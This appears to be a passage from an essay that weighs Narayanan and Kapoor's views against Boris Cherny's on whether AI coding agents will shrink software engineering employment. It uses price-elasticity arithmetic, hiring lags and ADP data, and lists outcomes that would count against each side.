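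Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor call delivery is technical work, including testing, integration and maintenance. In Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny* (2026), Cherny says that 20 to 30 agent routines run every day at Anthropic to delete unused code, add tests and merge duplicated parts, and that they are gradually taking over maintenance. He also describes an 11-day run in which AI rewrote a whole codebase in another programming language from a single prompt. These are an insider's examples, and both involve work that is fairly easy to check. But they make it difficult to argue that delivery as a whole is hard to automate.

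Accountability is a better argument for keeping human engineers, but it protects fewer jobs than it might seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who supervises while the machine does the lifting. A building site needs someone to operate the crane, but far fewer people than it would need to lift everything by hand. If agents could test each other's work well, a law requiring a human signature might preserve only one engineering job in ten.

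The two sides are closest on deciding what to build. Cherny expects the people who build software to distinguish themselves by understanding users and judging what is worth making, and Narayanan and Kapoor nearly agree. They disagree more about who will do software work. In the February interview that Munis reported, Cherny expected everyone to be coding by the end of the year. Narayanan and Kapoor bet that software work won't pass to people who aren't software engineers, because earlier hopes that a new language would let everyone program were never realized. But they leave open whether today's engineers will adapt best to the new roles.

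The other part of the reply is that employment lags behind AI's abilities. A company that needs fewer engineers has little reason to lay off the extra ones, because it would have to pay severance and would lose people who know its systems. If 10% of its engineers leave each year and it stops replacing them, it will have 27% fewer after three years without any layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point themselves, which weakens their use of the layoff record. The first models that METR measured at 12 hours or more came out in 2026, and the ADP data end in June of that year, so the data can't show much of what those models will do to hiring.

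### How cheaper software can create work for engineers

Even if AI makes each engineer much more productive, employers may not need fewer of them. Suppose 100 engineers complete 100 projects a year, and each project costs $200,000. AI then doubles each engineer's output, and the price of a project falls to $100,000, ignoring the cost of running the AI. If demand also doubles, to 200 projects a year, companies still need 100 engineers. They need 125 if customers want 250 projects, but only 75 if customers want 150.

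Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, e. If engineers become U times as productive, the price falls by the same factor, and demand rises by a factor of U^e, then

engineers needed = U^(e − 1) × the original number

Doubling productivity raises employment by 15% if the elasticity of demand is 1.2, but lowers it by 13% if the elasticity is 0.8. With a twentyfold gain, the level at which Daniel Kokotajlo would count AI as an Automated Coder, employment would rise by 82% or fall by 45% at those same elasticities. A small disagreement about the elasticity therefore matters far more as AI improves, and nobody has seen how customers respond to a twentyfold fall in the price of software.

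History suggests that demand for software is highly elastic. The number of programmers in the United States grew from almost none in 1950 to millions, even as better tools kept making each of them more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with farming, where machines destroyed most of the jobs because people can eat only so much. But demand for some kinds of software may also be limited. The GitHub study found that total use of mobile apps didn't rise after agents made them easier to produce, presumably because users have only so much time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the growth to come from businesses, which can always find another process to automate.

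The calculation also assumes that every project still needs engineers. If an agent can complete a project alone, extra demand for software leads companies to buy more computing rather than hire more people. Extra demand therefore helps engineers only while they still do some of the work. The narrower job of "programmer", which is mostly execution and is a separate category in American statistics, has been shrinking for two decades while software engineering has grown.

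### Outcomes that would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if the number of software engineers fell for several years while companies shipped more software than ever. A fall during a recession, or after a collapse in AI investment, would be much weaker evidence against it. An earlier sign would be releases beginning to rise as fast as the amount of code, which would suggest that agents had started to do the deciding and delivering as well. Another would be the gap in the ADP data spreading to experienced engineers, who do more of that work. It would also count against their view if companies stopped having people review important software and had no more failures or lawsuits than before.

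The executives' predictions are easiest to test at their own companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have the best models, staff who know how to use them, and no need to wait for a cautious legal department or an old computer system. If both are still hiring more software engineers in 2028, and those engineers still have to step in during most day-long tasks, slow adoption won't be a good explanation. In the wider economy, the strongest evidence against the predictions would be the gap among young workers closing while companies used more and more AI. The share of code that AI writes won't show which side is right, because both already expect it to approach 100%.
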